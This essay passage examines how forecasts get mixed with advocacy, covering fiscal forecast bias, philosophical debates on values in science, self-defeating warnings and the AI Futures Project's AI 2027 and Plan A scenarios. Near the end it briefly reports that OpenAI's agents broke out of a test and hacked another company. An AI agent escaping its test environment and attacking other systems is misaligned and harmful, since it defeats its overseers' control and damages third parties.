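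Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that eurozone governments' budget forecasts were especially optimistic when their deficits were above the 3% limit, which is when they most needed to promise an improvement. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body supplied the forecasts. In 2019 Roel Beetsma and colleagues likewise found that forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in European countries with independent fiscal councils. Careful governments may be more likely to set up such councils, which would make the councils seem more effective than they are. But it is harder to explain why the bias was larger above the 3% limit unless governments had a motive to be optimistic.

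An independent forecaster can still be wrong in the same direction for years. The Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly expected British productivity growth to recover after the financial crisis, and it didn't cut its forecast substantially until 2017. Removing the forecast from the chancellor's control didn't prevent this error, because the chancellor's wishes weren't the cause.

### Can a forecaster leave values to others?

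In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on what happens if she is wrong. She should require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, Ruth can't announce that the code-breaking computer "will arrive within ten years" without first judging how bad a mistake would be.

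Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities instead. A batch of polio vaccine might be given to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof for calling it "safe" suits both uses. If a scientist reports the probability that the batch contains live virus, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

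Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that someone who reports a 20% probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey held that being 20% confident is just a state of belief, so the person hasn't had to accept anything further. That seems right about a forecaster's private beliefs. But a published probability often comes out of a long calculation that requires the forecaster to make many choices.

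Heather Douglas drew attention in 2000 to the choices scientists make when they classify evidence. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about how many contained tumours. Counting doubtful growths as tumours risks a false alarm about dioxin, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. Any probability a statistician later calculates from the counts depends on how the pathologists classified those growths.

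Gregor Betz defended the separation in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge their findings, for example by giving a range, until they are beyond reasonable doubt, and that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before stating something practically certain. But a safe enough hedge may be useless. Ruth could be almost sure that a reasonable estimate for the next five years lies between 2% and 70%, but a bank with a 10% threshold can't use that range to make a decision.

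When applied to a technology forecast, Jeffrey's reply works least well on the choice of model. Suppose the right answer from Ruth's data is 25%, but her program contains two mistakes, one adding 10 percentage points and the other subtracting 15, so it gives 20%. She dreads the machine and thinks 20% looks too low, so she searches for an error and fixes the one that subtracted 15 points. The program now gives 35%, which looks reasonable to her, and she stops. A colleague who thought the danger overblown would have accepted 20% and found neither mistake. Although both report probabilities, how much they fear the machine determines when they stop checking.

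Ruth could reduce this problem by settling on her list of checks before she sees any results, or by asking the colleague to check as well.

The choice of question does less damage. Ruth gives the machine an 8% chance of arriving within three years, 25% within five and 63% within ten. A bank that needs five years to replace its encryption has good reason to ask for the five-year figure. Its needs determine which figure it sees first but don't change any of them, and Ruth can publish the whole curve for everyone else.

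Headlines fall somewhere between forecasts and recommendations. "One in four chance of code-breaking machine by 2031" and "Banks' codes probably safe until 2031" express the same belief to people who may read no further. Ruth can limit her own discretion by always leading with the same type of summary, as a weather service gives the chance of rain whether or not rain is likely, but newspapers can still write their own headlines.

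Rudner and Douglas are right that a forecaster's values can affect her numbers without her noticing, but that doesn't justify changing the numbers on purpose. Douglas doesn't think it does either. In her view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't replace it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Tetlock and Mellers remark that if someone in an intelligence agency had known enough to forecast the September 11 attacks, the attacks would not have happened. The forecast would then have looked like a false alarm.

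Not every warning has this problem. Ruth's date for the code-breaking computer doesn't depend on whether banks replace their encryption, though a forecast of how much thieves will steal with it does. AI forecasters do have the problem, because a government might believe their dates and stop the technology from being developed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new kind of drone has a 40% chance of causing a serious accident next year if parliament does nothing, and a 5% chance if it passes a safety law. Parliament takes her seriously, so the chance that it passes the law is twice whatever probability of an accident she announces. If she announces 40%, the law has an 80% chance of passing and the probability of an accident falls to 12%, which makes her forecast wrong. If she announces 12% instead, the law has only a 24% chance of passing and the probability of an accident is 32%, so that forecast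 is wrong too.

There is a figure that survives being announced. If she says q, the probability of an accident becomes

0.05 × 2q + 0.40 × (1 − 2q) = 0.40 − 0.70q,

which equals q when q is about 24%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a figure exists as long as people's response to the forecast has no sudden jumps. But 24% is little use to parliament, since it includes a guess about how parliament will vote. Members need to know that the law would cut the risk from 40% to 5%.

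She should therefore publish those two numbers, each conditional on a stated policy. Her announcement can change how likely the law is without making either number wrong. The Congressional Budget Office in the United States similarly projects the federal budget assuming that current laws generally stay the same. When it later checks an old projection, it removes the estimated effects of laws that Congress has passed since. This makes the check fairer, but the office estimates many of those effects itself, so the check depends partly on its own models.

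Nobody can score the forecast for the policy that parliament didn't choose. If parliament passes the law and no accident follows, the risk without the law might have been 40% or 1%. People still argue about the millennium bug for the same reason. Many feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that did much less also had few failures. This is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, though they may have benefited from software that others had already repaired.

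A forecaster who wants the law can take advantage of this. Suppose she believes the risk without the law is 40% but says it is 90%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.25 if parliament doesn't pass the law. If it persuades parliament to pass the law, no one will score her forecast, so she risks less the more persuasive she is.

Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a solution in 2011. The decision maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the forecaster's score by the chance the chosen option had. If parliament rejected the law by lottery one time in ten, and multiplied the forecaster's penalty by ten whenever it did, exaggerating would again add 0.25 to her average penalty. No parliament will hold a lottery over a safety law it wants, but a regulator might introduce a new rule in randomly chosen regions first. Both of her forecasts would then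 be tested against some evidence.

### From AI 2027 to Plan A

The AI Futures Project has tried to separate prediction from advice by putting them in different publications. It presented *AI 2027* as a forecast. In July 2026 it released a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to let each other inspect the data centres where companies train new systems. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040, whereas without the deal it would have arrived in 2030. The year in the title is therefore what the writers hope a policy will achieve, and readers who mistake it for a forecast will think the writers have become far less worried about AI.

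Even 2030 was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, rather than the whole group's forecast. Kokotajlo himself expected superintelligence sooner. He told Lawfare, a website about law and national security, in August 2026 that the group wanted its scenarios to cover different default years.

Much of Plan A still consists of forecasts. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo explains that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes how the same rule shaped the story. The writers decided that America would make only good choices, but other countries had to behave believably.

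Plan A is thus a very long conditional forecast, and its predictions about what follows the deal can be scored only if governments adopt the policy. It predicts that only 8% of Americans will have jobs by 2036–37. The writers give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, so on their own figures there is at least an 80% chance that nobody will be able to score that prediction. Readers can check the chapters set before the deal, such as the one in which AI is the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election.

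The difference between a forecast and a recommendation isn't always clear. In the scenario, the American government shares the wealth from AI with its citizens and gives foreigners a smaller payment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer equal payments in the long run, and that the smaller one was a concession to what governments would probably do. He also wishes the story had shown America regulating its own companies before approaching China, because that is "both more plausible and a better strategy". The first reason is about forecasting and the second is about policy, and a reader of a story revised this way couldn't tell which had mattered more.

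*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a broader complaint from Krier, an AI policy researcher. He thinks the scenario blends description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that so much detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. The response agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly and defends the exercise of planning. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. That is true, but it doesn't tell readers which of the unlikely events the writers expect and which they only hope for. The group published a supplement on this, and Kokotajlo accepts that they could have been clearer. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the scenario's front page calls it "primarily" a recommendation, which is more accurate than the announcement.

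The AI Futures Project also separates its forecasts from its recommendations only by publishing them in different documents. According to its website, Kokotajlo oversees both its research and its policy recommendations. It published proposals for regulating American AI companies on 5 August 2026 and new forecasts on 16 August, and Lifland and Halstead worked on both. Lifland and colleagues say that the rush to finish Plan A was one reason the forecasts were late. In Britain, by contrast, the chancellor doesn't write the forecasts used to judge whether the government can afford a tax cut.

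People who have spent a year on a plan for surviving superintelligence have some interest in it arriving soon. If that interest had been influencing their forecasts, their dates should have moved earlier as the work went on, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later during the first half of that year. The same interest could still influence a group's forecasts in another year.

The group also publishes probabilities that its advice will fail, which advocates rarely do. According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% by August, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance that governments would do nothing from 30% to 20%. An advocate has a reason to give Plan A a high enough probability to make it look attainable, but people will be able to check whether governments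 adopted it.

In November the AI Futures Project put its new forecasts and its call for a pause in the same post. A reader who opposes a pause can still apply her own threshold to the group's probabilities, as the hotel could with the 20%, but she may be less inclined to believe them when they come with a demand she rejects. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, has the line "This is not a statement of policy" above its foreword. The AI Futures Project could go further, with little extra work, by asking forecasters who have taken no position on a pause to supply the default date for its next plan.
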